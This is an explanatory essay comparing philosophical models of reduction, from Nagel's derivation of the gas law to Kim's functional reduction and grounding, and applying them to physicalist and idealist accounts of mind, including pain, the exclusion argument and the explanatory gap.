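# Reducing Physics to Consciousness: Idealist and Physicalist Reductions Compared

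## What does it mean to reduce one thing to another?

Reducing one kind of thing to another means showing that facts about the first are nothing over and above facts about the second, so that the second explain the first. Temperature in a gas is the standard example. Physicists once studied heat as a separate subject, with its own concepts and laws. In the nineteenth century they worked out that a hotter gas is one whose molecules have more energy of motion. This explained what temperature consists in without implying that it was an illusion.

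Philosophers have tried to do the same with mind and matter, in both directions. Physicalism is the view that all concrete facts (facts about things and events, as opposed to numbers and other abstractions) hold in virtue of physical facts, so a physicalist would try to explain a pain in terms of nerve cells. Idealism is the view that all concrete facts hold in virtue of mental facts, so an idealist must explain how tables, electrons and the laws of physics could consist in experiences or in the minds that have them. The facts that explain the others and are not themselves reduced form the reduction base, which is physical for the physicalist and mental for the idealist.

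Reduction is a stronger claim than dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that someone may accept that a bodily state is more fundamental than a pain and still deny that the pain reduces to it. Philosophers disagree about what more a reduction has to establish. The main candidates are translation, logical derivation, identity, the filling of a causal role, and ground. Each is easiest to understand as an attempt to fix a defect in another.

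### Translation

Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle held the most straightforward view, that an object reduces to other objects if one can translate every statement about it into statements about them. In 1928 he tried to translate all of language into statements about immediate experience. Within a few years, largely under Otto Neurath's influence, he had switched to a physical language, which describes objects in space and time, because different observers can check the same physical statement but not one another's experiences. Even then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism*, his official position was that the choice of language did not matter so long as all the sciences shared it.

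The best reductions in science are not translations, because the terms they connect differ in meaning. *The Structure of Science* (1961), by the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, gives the example of someone who says that a glass of milk is at 10 °C. Most people who talk this way know nothing about the molecules in milk, yet they understand each other. The word "temperature" got its meaning from thermometers long before anyone connected it with molecular motion, and nobody could have discovered that connection by analyzing the word.

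### Derivation, and the case of the gas

Nagel replaced translation with logical deduction. On his model, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other theory's assumptions. This is straightforward when the two theories share a vocabulary. Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies, for example, and both describe distances, times and motions. The deduction is harder when the reduced theory contains a term that the base theory lacks. Apart from trivial exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is missing from its premises, so one cannot deduce a law about temperature from mechanics alone.

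Nagel set two formal conditions for reduction. Connectability requires assumptions, now called bridge laws or bridge principles, that link terms found only in the reduced theory to terms of the base theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the base theory and these bridge laws.

His own example was the law of ideal gases. The base is Newtonian mechanics plus some hypotheses about what a gas is: a very large number N of tiny elastic molecules, which exert forces only in collisions, and which are equally likely to be in any part of the container and to move in any direction. Put them in a cubical box of side L and volume V. A molecule of mass m that moves toward one wall at speed v bounces back and so gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It returns to that wall after a time 2L/v, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. Add up the forces from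 all N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, L², and the result is the pressure:

p = (N/V) × m × (average of v²)

Here v is only the part of the motion that runs toward or away from that wall. Space has three dimensions and the molecules favor none of them, so the average of v² is one third of the average squared speed overall. A molecule's kinetic energy is half its mass times its squared speed. Writing u for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, and collecting the factors, gives

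pV = (2/3)Nu

Up to this point everything is mechanics and averaging, and temperature has not appeared. Laboratory work on gases, meanwhile, had produced the ideal gas law,

pV = NkT

where T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The left-hand sides match. The right-hand sides match too if

u = (3/2)kT

This last equation is the bridge. Substituting it into the mechanical result gives the gas law, since (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT. It also lets us calculate the mean kinetic energy per molecule, which at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The figure is the same for helium and nitrogen, though the lighter helium atoms must move faster to have that energy.

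The argument also needs a second bridge. It identifies the p in the mechanical equation, which is the force of molecular impacts per unit area of wall, with the p in the gas law, which is what a pressure gauge measures. Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, notes that textbooks usually leave this identification unstated. It is hard to doubt, but the deduction is invalid without it.

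Nagel considers whether u = (3/2)kT is a truth about meanings, a convention that physicists adopt, or a factual hypothesis. The example of the milk drinker rules out the first. He says that whether the equation is a convention or a hypothesis depends on how one sets out the theory. If the theory of molecules connects with measurement only through temperature, nothing could test the equation, and it works as a convention. If other parts of the theory connect with measured viscosity or heat flow, a physicist can calculate u from those measurements and check whether it is proportional to temperature, so the equation is a factual hypothesis.

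This matters because the derivation alone looks rigged, since the bridge is exactly the equation that makes the gas law come out. Nagel concedes this, and he thinks physicists would rightly be unimpressed if the gas law were the only thing anyone could deduce from the theory of molecules. The theory impressed them because it had other consequences that fit the evidence. If we assume that molecules take up some room and attract one another slightly, the same theory yields van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better than the ideal law does. The constant in the gas law also turns out to depend on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Physicists can work out that number from the jittering of small particles in a fluid (Brownian motion) or from the structure of crystals, and the values agree. All of this evidence is independent of the law that the bridge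 helps to derive.

### What an identity adds to a correlation

An equation such as u = (3/2)kT leaves open whether there are two quantities that always vary together or one quantity with two names. The difference doesn't matter for some purposes, but it is crucial to the question of what exists. A case from the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why.

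Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. According to the Wiedemann-Franz law, the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity is proportional to the metal's temperature. Using this as a bridge law, one can derive facts about electrical conduction from facts about heat conduction, and vice versa. But nobody thinks that either reduces to the other. Both reduce to the atomic structure of the metal, which also explains why they are correlated. So a reliable correlation and a valid derivation may not be enough for a reduction.

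The philosopher Jaegwon Kim concluded that the bridge between two properties has to be an identity. If the properties merely always occur together, the world still contains both and nothing has become simpler. An identity also removes the need to find a mechanism that keeps them together. Water is H₂O, so no mechanism has to connect the two.

Philosophers interested in the unity of science often hold, with Nagel, that a derivation is worth having even when its bridge laws are one-way conditionals, because it connects two bodies of knowledge. That seems right about unity. But correlations between experiences and brains cannot establish either physicalism or idealism, because a dualist, who thinks mind and matter are two distinct kinds of thing, can accept them all.

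The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out formal objections to treating reduction as derivation. If reduction were only derivation, every theory would reduce to itself, because every theory follows from itself. Every theory would also reduce to any inconsistent theory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Two theories can also each follow from the other, but reduction should go only one way. If temperature reduces to molecular motion, molecular motion should not reduce to temperature.

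The gas example shows that the last complaint is substantive. Kuipers points out that the standard bridge law works equally well in reverse. Replacing kT with (2/3)u in pV = NkT gives pV = (2/3)Nu. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that this part of the theory of molecules reduces to the laws of heat.

Kuipers's remedy is a weaker bridge. Two bodies are in thermal equilibrium when contact between them leaves the thermal state of both unchanged, and he proposes that for two gases to be in thermal equilibrium just is for their molecules to have equal mean kinetic energy. Together with the mechanical equation, this identity implies that pV for a fixed number of molecules depends only on the thermal state, in the same way for every gas. This is the ideal gas law, once pV is used to define the temperature scale. The reverse derivation no longer works, because we can know that two gases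 have equal mean kinetic energies without knowing what that energy is. The gas law therefore cannot yield the mechanical equation unless we already grant that the equation holds for at least one gas. On this account, the more basic identity helps explain the formula u = (3/2)kT, which textbooks simply assume.

Nagel's model partly avoids the other two complaints because it requires more than deduction. He also required evidence for the assumptions of the base, which excludes contradictions, and he required that a significant reduction correct or extend the theory it reduces, which no theory does for itself. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) go further in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defending his model as the right analysis of how theories reduce to one another. They argue that the alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions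 that do not refute the model. The direction of reduction looks like one of those questions. Identifying temperature with molecular energy does not settle it, because identity holds in both directions.

### Functional reduction

In *L'émergence, les modèles de réduction et le mental*, Kim (2000) approached reduction through the problem of emergence. Some philosophers hold that certain properties of wholes are emergent, meaning that nobody could predict or explain them from the underlying conditions. Kim thought Nagel's model was poorly suited to judging such claims because it takes bridge laws as premises, and those laws are what emergentists want explained.

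Kim's alternative, functional reduction, starts by defining the thing in terms of its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it does. It then looks for whatever in the base plays that role. In a 2005 book, Kim added that there must also be a theory of how the thing in the base plays it. *Functional Reduction with a Third Step* (Endicott 2023) quotes the passage in full. Kim's example is the gene. He defines a gene as whatever encodes and transmits genetic information. In organisms on Earth, that turns out to be DNA, and molecular biology explains how DNA does it.

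Temperature fits the pattern. It is, roughly, whatever evens out between bodies in contact and raises the pressure of a gas in a sealed rigid container. Mean kinetic energy does both, because fast molecules lose energy to slow ones in collisions until the averages are equal, and faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. This explains why thermometers respond to molecular energy, so we don't have to take the link between temperature and mean kinetic energy on trust.

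Endicott argues that the added explanation is indispensable, at least for physicalists. Otherwise, it could be a brute fact that DNA transmits genetic information, and believers in emergence expect brute facts at that level. He also thinks the explanation nearly always concerns parts. For example, water expands when it freezes because its molecules, with less thermal energy to break their hydrogen bonds, settle into a more open structure. On his account, a reduction has more layers than on Kim's, with the properties of parts explaining the powers of wholes.

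Esfeld, Sachse and Soom argue in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* that functional reduction needs bridges, although doing without them was supposed to be one of its merits. Classical genetics defines a gene by its effects on inherited traits, such as the color of blossoms, while molecular biology describes DNA in its own terms. To identify DNA as what fills the gene's role, one has to recognize the molecules' effects as the effects in the definition, and that recognition is a bridge. A weaker, one-way bridge, which says that anything with a certain molecular makeup is a gene of a certain type, is enough to explain each instance, even if genes of the same type can differ in their molecules. But it doesn't allow general laws to be derived, because no single molecular description covers all the cases. Pain raises the same difficulty, along with the more basic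 question of whether a causal role captures what pain is.

### Ground

Much recent work in metaphysics uses another notion, ground, to capture the direction of dependence, which derivation and identity leave out. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, but not as a later effect of it. A set exists in virtue of its members, and the hole in a Swiss cheese depends on the cheese. On the usual account, two facts never ground each other, and no fact grounds itself. The gas is at 300 K in virtue of how its molecules are moving, not the other way around.

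Philosophers disagree about how ground relates to reduction. Some take every reduction to be a case of ground. Others reply that reduction is identity, which is symmetric, while ground is not, so the two must be different relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raphael van Riel answers that a claim of reduction depends on how one describes the thing as well as on what the thing is. Temperature and mean kinetic energy can be the same thing, even though only the molecular description shows what that thing consists in. Jessica Wilson doubts that a primitive relation of ground helps anyone understand dependence at all.

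Wilson's doubt has a practical side. It is easy to assert that the mental grounds the physical, or the physical the mental, without offering anything like the calculation for the gas. A claim about ground specifies which way a reduction is supposed to run, but showing that it does run that way still requires a bridge and an explanation. Supervenience, an older notion, is weaker still. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical one. That could be true even if experiences were something extra that arose from brains by special laws of nature.

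### Reduction and elimination

Reducing a thing to something else does not deny that the thing exists, whereas eliminating it does. Nagel argues that if scientists one day state in full the physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, they will have explained headaches without showing them to be illusory. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but when they understood oxygen's role, they stopped believing in phlogiston instead of explaining what it consists in.

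There is a range between the two, because reductions usually correct what they reduce. When Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism absorbed the older science of optics, physicists found that one of the central laws of optics, Fresnel's law about the relative intensities of light, was slightly off. This correction gave no reason to doubt that light exists. But if a theory needs enough correction, it becomes doubtful whether the corrected version is still about the same thing. Some philosophers expect our ordinary beliefs about the mind to be abandoned, as phlogiston was.

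Idealists can also reduce some things and eliminate others. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish bishop and philosopher, reduced tables and chairs to collections of ideas but denied that matter exists. Whether this view defends common sense or attacks it depends largely on whether one thinks the ordinary belief in tables already includes a belief in matter.

### A base of matter or a base of mind

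Nothing in the models above requires the base to be physical. Nagel's conditions concern two theories and the statements that link them. The definition of a causal role allows any kind of occupant, and ground applies to facts of every sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reductionism "ontologically neutral", meaning that it could be true of a world with nothing physical in it, provided that world had some base to which everything else reduced. Most reductionists today are physicalists, but the concept of reduction does not require them to be.

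So an idealist who says that physics reduces to consciousness is using "reduces" correctly, and the claim has to meet the same standard as the reduction of the gas law. That example supports four tests.

1. The base is described without the target. The mechanical derivation starts from masses, speeds and a box. Had its premises mentioned hot molecules, it would have explained nothing about heat. Kim imposes the same rule on functional reduction. A reduction of tables to experiences must likewise describe the experiences without relying on tables.

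2. The bridge is stated. For the gas this means u = (3/2)kT, or the equality of mean kinetic energies in thermal equilibrium, together with the identification of pressure with molecular impacts. Until someone writes such statements down, critics cannot ask whether they are identities or mere correlations, or whether there is any evidence for them.

3. The target's facts and laws are shown to follow. It is not enough that molecules could somehow be behind the behavior of gases. The equation pV = NkT comes out, with the right dependence on each quantity. A corrected law will do as well as the original, and van der Waals' law does better.

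4. The base is simpler than what it explains, or has support from elsewhere. This test excludes the theory that reduces to itself and the bridge that someone has invented to fit a single law. It also excludes a base that contains every fact about the target under another name, from which those facts would follow without any gain. The kinetic theory passes on both counts, since a few assumptions cover many laws and much of the evidence for them comes from outside the study of heat.

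A proposed reduction that fails one of these tests may still be true. Nagel insists that whether one theory reduces to another depends on the date. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but it did not reduce to the mechanics of 1700, although gases have not changed since then. A proposal that fails may need a better theory of the base, as the idea that heat is motion once did. Until that theory arrives, the proposal remains a hypothesis about what reduces to what, and its defenders cannot claim the explanation that a finished reduction would give.

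## How far do physicalist reductions of the mind succeed?

Physicalists have worked hard on reducing the mind since the 1950s, and pain is their usual test case. A pain has obvious causes, such as a burn, and obvious effects, such as crying out and pulling one's hand away. Physicalists have made much more progress in accounting for these causes and effects than for the fact that pain hurts.

Philosophers conventionally call the brain event that goes with pain "C-fiber stimulation", after a type of nerve fiber that carries pain signals. The phrase stands in for whatever neuroscientists eventually find. Kim calls this fictional neurophysiology in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

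### Pain as a brain process

In the 1950s many philosophers and psychologists were behaviorists, who took mental states to be ways of behaving or tendencies to behave. An itch, for example, was a temporary tendency to scratch. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place accepted this kind of analysis for knowing and wanting, but thought that sensations and mental images had to be inner events. He argued that this does not imply dualism, because the inner events could be brain processes.

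Place did not mean that the word "pain" means a brain process. People can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains, and there is no contradiction in saying that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in their brain. He compared the claim to "His table is an old packing case." The two descriptions differ in meaning, and only observation can show that they describe the same object.

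But the same observations would also fit two separate events that always occur together. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, and nobody concludes that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. Place thought we identify lightning with an electric discharge because physics explains how a discharge through the atmosphere produces the visual stimulation that makes people report a flash. So to identify consciousness with brain processes, scientists would have to explain people's reports of their experiences in terms of what happens in their brains.

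The physiologist Charles Sherrington doubted that anyone could explain conscious experience in terms of brain processes, because nothing in the chain of physical events in the brain hints at the bright disc a person sees when looking at the sun. Place thought such doubts rested on what he named the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of treating a report of an experience as a description of an object on an internal screen. On his account, someone who reports a green afterimage is only reporting the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a patch of green light. They are not describing a green object, which would have no place in physics because nothing in the brain is green.

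Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended the theory that sensations are brain processes, mainly on grounds of simplicity. If sensations were something more than brain processes, fundamental laws would have to connect them with arrangements of billions of neurons, but he expected fundamental laws to concern simple constituents. He could not believe in such laws, though he admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith". He also thought that no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause sensations but sensations have no physical effects. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that the earth came into being around 4000 BC with its fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained.

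Smart worried most about the objection that a pain might be a brain process and still have a non-physical quality, its painfulness. He replied that reports of sensations are neutral about what sensations are. "I see a yellowish-orange afterimage" means roughly that something is going on in me like what goes on when I really see an orange, which leaves open whether it is a brain process. The reply works only if people can tell that two experiences are alike without being able to say how, and Smart was not sure that they can.

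The identity theory links the mental to the physical by claiming that pain is C-fiber stimulation, but it does not meet the standard set by the reduction of the gas law to molecular motion. Molecular motion explains why a heated gas pushes harder on its container, whereas nothing in a description of C-fibers explains why their firing should be a pain rather than an itch.

### Pain as whatever plays the role of pain

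In the 1960s, the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis offered an explanation of this kind. Armstrong defined a mental state as one "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Materialism, Then and Now*). On this view, behaviorists were right that the concept of pain is tied to behavior, but pain is the inner cause of that behavior, and neuroscience can discover what that cause is.

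Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, set this out as a deduction:

1. What makes something an experience of a certain kind is its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects.
2. Physical events have only physical explanations, so anything that has typical effects on behavior is physical.
3. Therefore experiences are physical states. They must be neural ones, since no other physical states seem able to play the roles.

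Lewis's analogy was a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked means being in the state that results from setting the combination and that lets the lock open when someone pulls gently. If we take the lock apart, we find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, which lets the lock open. So, for this kind of lock, being unlocked is having the slots aligned, and there's nothing further to explain about why the two go together.

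This is a stronger argument than Smart's, because anyone who accepts both premises must accept the identity, whether or not they care about simplicity. It also improves on behaviorism. Lewis's definition covers only typical causes and effects, so a permanently paralyzed person can be in pain without showing it, and a perfect actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any. A mental state's role can also involve other mental states. Pain, for instance, typically causes a desire to be rid of it, and that desire has its own role.

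Godfrey-Smith objects that the approach, at least in Armstrong's form, fails for beliefs. Two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may act differently, depending on what they want and what else they believe. Even if a quiz show offers a million dollars for the right answer, one of them may suspect a trick and give a different answer. A belief therefore has no typical behavior of its own that a definition could mention. He thinks the remedy is to consider all of a person's beliefs and desires together, including how strongly they hold each belief, as the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey did in 1926. Pain is an easier case because its usual causes and effects vary much less with the sufferer's opinions.

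### Octopuses, Martians and local reductions

Lewis's lock is unlocked when its slots line up, but other locks work differently. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued that pain can also have different physical bases, and that it is therefore a functional state of the whole organism, comparable to a state of a computing machine. In the passage in *Putnam on identity theory*, he says the identity theory "has collapsed" if a mammal and an octopus share even one psychological state whose physical basis differs between them.

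The philosopher Jerry Fodor extended this argument to psychology and other sciences outside physics. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, outlines it in three steps, which for pain are as follows:

1. If pain is identical with some physical property, or reduces to it, then it is a law that pain occurs when and only when that property does.
2. Pain can occur without that property, because creatures with different physical makeups can be in pain.
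3. So pain is not identical with that property and does not reduce to it.

Kim's earliest reply was that the second step does not follow from physical differences alone. Two samples of an ideal gas can have the same temperature although their molecules have different positions and directions, because they share a mean kinetic energy. Two kinds of brain might likewise share a less obvious physical property. Defenders of the argument answer that computers make this look unlikely. One machine may add numbers with electric charges in silicon and another with flashes of light, and nobody can identify a physical condition that all adding machines meet and nothing else does.

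Lewis suggested instead that reductions could be local. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, just as being unlocked is a different physical state in different locks. But brains also vary within a species, and even in one person over time. After an injury, a region that used to do one job can take over another. Kim accepts this and allows reductions to be as local as necessary, down to one person's pain at one moment. On his view, if a creature is in pain because it is in a certain physical state, then that instance of pain is that instance of the physical state.

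This reply answers the claim that multiple realizability refutes physicalism, since each individual pain may still be physical. But it achieves less than the reduction of temperature did. Kim concedes that if pain is many different physical states, it lacks the unity that scientists expect of a natural kind. There may be few laws about pain in general, as opposed to laws about human pain, octopus pain and so on.

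Lewis later posed a harder puzzle, which Alter, Howell and Kind discuss in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*. A Martian might feel pain although its body is nothing like ours, and a madman might feel pain although his pain has none of the usual causes and effects. Defining pain by its causal role accounts for the Martian but seems to exclude the madman. Lewis proposed that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population, which for the madman is humans. Oddly, this means that whether the madman is in pain depends partly on how other people's nervous systems work.

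### The exclusion argument

After Putnam and Fodor, most philosophers of mind gave up on reducing mental properties to physical ones, though many remained physicalists. They held that the mental supervenes on the physical but that mental properties are distinct from physical properties. Kim's exclusion argument is an attempt to show that this position is unstable, because it leaves the mind with nothing to do. It has four premises:

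- Supervenience: every mental event depends on, and is determined by, a physical event that occurs at the same time.
- Causal closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, then no other event at that time is also its cause, except in cases of genuine overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
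- Distinctness: mental properties are not physical properties.

Now suppose that a headache makes someone want an aspirin.

1. By supervenience, the desire occurs because a certain brain state occurs. Call it P*. Given P*, the person would have had the desire no matter what came before.
2. So the headache can cause the desire only by causing P*. In the same way, the only way to relieve a headache is to change the state of the brain.
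3. The headache also depends on a brain state, P. Since P is enough for the headache, and the headache is enough for P*, P is enough for P*. So P is a cause of P* too.
4. By distinctness, the headache and P are two different things. By exclusion, only one of them can be the cause of P*.
5. If we choose the headache, closure still requires a physical cause at the same time, and P is there to be that cause. So we have to choose P.
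6. The headache therefore causes neither P* nor the desire.

Kim compares the headache and the desire to two successive shadows of a moving car. One shadow regularly follows the other, but the car causes both.

This conclusion is hard to accept because if beliefs and desires cause nothing, nobody acts for reasons. Kim points out that perception, memory and reasoning also depend on mental causes. He thinks physicalists cannot give up supervenience or closure, and he sees no good way to challenge exclusion, so he gives up distinctness. If the headache is P, they are one cause rather than two.

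Closure allows immaterial souls, provided that they never affect anything physical, so it does not assume that physicalism is true. Critics most often attack the exclusion premise. Melnyk, in a review of *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, gives the example of getting tipsy on five whiskeys. Drinking the whiskeys is a sufficient cause of being tipsy, and so is drinking the alcohol in them. These are different events, since whiskey isn't pure alcohol, but nobody would call this overdetermination. Melnyk concludes that an event can have two sufficient causes at once if they are closely enough related, and that a mental state and the physical state that realizes it are closely enough related.

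I think the example refutes the principle as Kim words it. But we understand how whiskey and alcohol are related, because whiskey contains alcohol. A physicalist who relies on this reply has to explain just as clearly how a pain is related to a brain state, and whether anyone can do this for the painfulness of pain is the very point in dispute.

### Deriving pain from a description of the brain

Kim's own proposal was a functional reduction of pain. He gives a simplified derivation, for a man called Jones:

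1. Jones's C-fibers are firing now.
2. In humans, tissue damage makes C-fibers fire, and their firing produces winces and groans.
3. To be in pain is, by definition, to be in a state that tissue damage produces and that produces winces and groans.
4. So Jones is in pain now.

The first two lines mention only physical and behavioral facts. The third gives the meaning of the word "pain", so it isn't a further fact about the world. Anyone who knew the physical facts could therefore have predicted Jones's pain, and could explain why C-fiber firing goes with pain rather than an itch. The derivation also solves the problem of mental causation for Jones, because his pain is the firing of his C-fibers and so causes whatever the firing causes.

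If the definition in the third line is correct, this reduction is as good in form as the reduction of the gas law. Kim believed that such definitions are available for beliefs, desires and intentions, but not for the way pain feels. Several well-known arguments support his view about pain.

### Three arguments that something is left out

In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" for the apparent failure of any physical account to show why a state feels as it does. The trouble begins at the first step of a functional reduction, because a causal role does not seem to capture how the state feels. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, turns this into an argument:

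1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and what they do.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

So far, the argument concerns only what we can explain. To show that physicalism is false, one also has to assume that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical.

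The most famous illustration is Frank Jackson's 1982 knowledge argument. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about color vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. Before she leaves, she does not know all the facts, because she doesn't know what it is like to see red.
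3. So there are facts that are not physical facts.

Chalmers mentions a real scientist in roughly Mary's position. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian who studied the physiology of color vision, had no working cones in his retinas and saw no colors.

Chalmers's own argument concerns zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no experiences. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe and Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain.

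1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false, because the physical facts do not guarantee the facts about experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

The second step is the obvious one to resist. It seems conceivable that water is not H₂O, yet most philosophers think water could not have been anything else. Brown, in *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, explains that, for Chalmers, when we imagine water without H₂O, we are imagining a world whose lakes contain some other substance that looks and behaves like water. That world is possible, and our only mistake is calling the substance water. Saul Kripke had argued that the same can't be said of pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas something can look like water without being water. So when we imagine a world with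 our physics and no pain, we don't seem to be misdescribing some other possibility.

Kim regards zombies as incoherent, but he needs only the weaker assumption that two people's experiences could be inverted. The two might behave in the same way and call the same things red, while one has the experiences when looking at tomatoes that the other has when looking at grass. If this is even possible, the causal role of an experience does not settle what it is like to have it, and the third line of Kim's derivation leaves out how pain feels.

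### Is the gap only in our concepts?

Many physicalists accept that nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, but deny that anything follows from this about what exists. In their view, "pain" and "C-fiber stimulation" are two concepts of one state. When Mary sees red, she gets a new way of thinking about a state she already knew everything about.

The philosopher Ned Block argues that identities never have explanations. We accept that water is H₂O because it lets us explain why water freezes when it does, and we can accept that pain is a brain state on similar grounds. Chalmers thinks the two cases differ. Someone who knew everything about H₂O, and about how people use the word "water", could work out that water is H₂O, but the physicalist admits that nobody could work out in this way that pain is C-fiber stimulation. The physicalist therefore has to accept a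 necessary truth that cannot be deduced from the physical facts, and Chalmers thinks there are no others like it.

Kim adds that we could never have good evidence for such an identity. An identity lets us redescribe what we have already explained, but in his view it explains nothing itself, so the success of our explanations is no evidence for it. Melnyk replies that a theory with one kind of state is simpler than a theory with two, and that simplicity counts as evidence. This argument, which Smart already gave in 1959, seems right, but it gives us a reason to believe the identity without showing why it holds.

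Some physicalists try to explain why the gap appears by saying that we have special concepts of our own experiences, either because we are directly acquainted with those experiences or because the concept of an experience contains the experience itself. Such concepts would have no logical connection to concepts from neuroscience, even if both referred to the same thing. Chalmers objects with a dilemma about whatever feature of our concepts is supposed to explain the gap. If a zombie could lack that feature, the physical facts don't explain it either. If a zombie must have it, it can't account for our knowledge of our experiences, since zombies have no experiences to know about.

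Other physicalists expect the gap to close as science advances. Thomas Nagel compared our position to that of Socrates being told that E = mc², which he would have lacked the concepts to understand. People also once thought that life needed a nonphysical ingredient. But biologists only had to explain life's functions, such as growth and reproduction, and Chalmers argues that explaining consciousness takes more than that. More discoveries about structure and function would not close the gap, and a science that went beyond structure and function might no longer count as physicalist.

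### Is the felt quality an illusion?

A bolder reply is that physicalists have nothing left to explain. In his postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1983), Lewis agrees that pain is a feeling, and says his theory of pain is already a theory of how pain feels. His opponent insists that there is further information about an experience, such as the taste of Vegemite, that nobody can have without having the experience. Lewis denies that such information exists. On his view, someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time gains the ability to recognize the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want more. Physics lectures don't teach these abilities, just as they don't teach people to ride a bicycle. So when Mary first sees red, she gains abilities but doesn't learn a new fact.

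Philosophers who go further and say that felt qualities only seem to exist are often called illusionists, and Daniel Dennett is the best known of them. Place's attack on the phenomenological fallacy comes close to this view, since he called the "phenomenal properties" of experience mythological. He thought theorists go wrong when they take a report of a green afterimage to describe something green, though he did not think the report itself is mistaken. Chalmers thinks the difference between Lewis's kind of view and outright denial is mostly verbal. Both sides agree that we can notice, report and act on our inner states, and that we are not conscious in any further sense. They disagree only about whether to call these abilities consciousness.

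This reply has two advantages. It needs no unexplained identity between pain and a brain state, and it replaces the hard question with one that neuroscientists know how to approach, which is why brains produce the conviction that experience is something more. But it denies what many people take to be the most certain thing they know. With most illusions, we can separate how a thing seems from how it is, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. But if I seem to be in agony, it is hard to see what more it would take for me to be in agony. Illusionists answer that this assumes seeming to be in pain is itself a felt quality, when it may only be a kind of judgment. I don't know of an argument that would settle this for both sides. Brown describes the disagreement as a basic division in the philosophy of mind between people who start from the idea that there is more to explain than functioning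 and people who don't.

### Physicalism near enough

Kim would not eliminate the felt qualities of experience, but he didn't believe that anyone could define them functionally or identify them with brain states. He concluded that physicalism is true of beliefs, desires and intentions but false of these qualities, which he called a "mental residue". By his own exclusion argument, they also have no physical effects. When you pull your hand away from a burn, the brain state that plays the role of pain is part of the cause, but the feeling of pain is not.

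Kim held that physicalists can reduce the similarities and differences between felt qualities, because these show up in behavior. You can obey a traffic light because red looks different from green to you, and it still would if your red were my green. Only the intrinsic character of each color is left unreduced, which is why Kim thought physicalism was the truth "near enough".

Both halves of the conclusion are open to dispute. Kim thought beliefs were reducible because we could not coherently deny them to something that functioned and behaved exactly as we do. Melnyk points out that philosophers have described apparent counterexamples, such as Block's machine that holds a normal conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Kim's argument about felt qualities shows at most that we cannot find a functional definition of pain by reflecting on the concept. Melnyk suggests that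 scientists might still discover that pain is a functional state, as they discovered that water is H₂O. If so, pain could be physical, though we would again have an identity we could not derive.

Kim thought the residue was important. He noted that philosophers most often name pleasure, the absence of pain, and happiness as good for their own sake, and that felt qualities may be the only things that ultimately matter to us.

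## What does it mean to say that everything is mental?

Kim could not reduce the felt qualities of experience to anything physical, so he left them as a residue. Idealists start from experience and try to reduce everything else to it. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers defines idealism by replacing "physical" with "mental" in the definition of physicalism. He uses "mental facts" to mean facts about which mental properties things have.

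Most idealists, like most physicalists, want to reduce things without eliminating them. Someone who thinks that a table consists in mental facts need not believe that the table has thoughts or that it is imaginary.

### Do idealists believe in tables?

*Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch 2023) describes Berkeley's kind of idealism as the view that only consciousness is fundamentally real and the physical world is "a kind of illusion". Berkeley would have objected. His *Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) replies at length to people who thought he had denied the existence of the sun, rivers and their own bodies, and insists that "we are not deprived of any one thing in nature".

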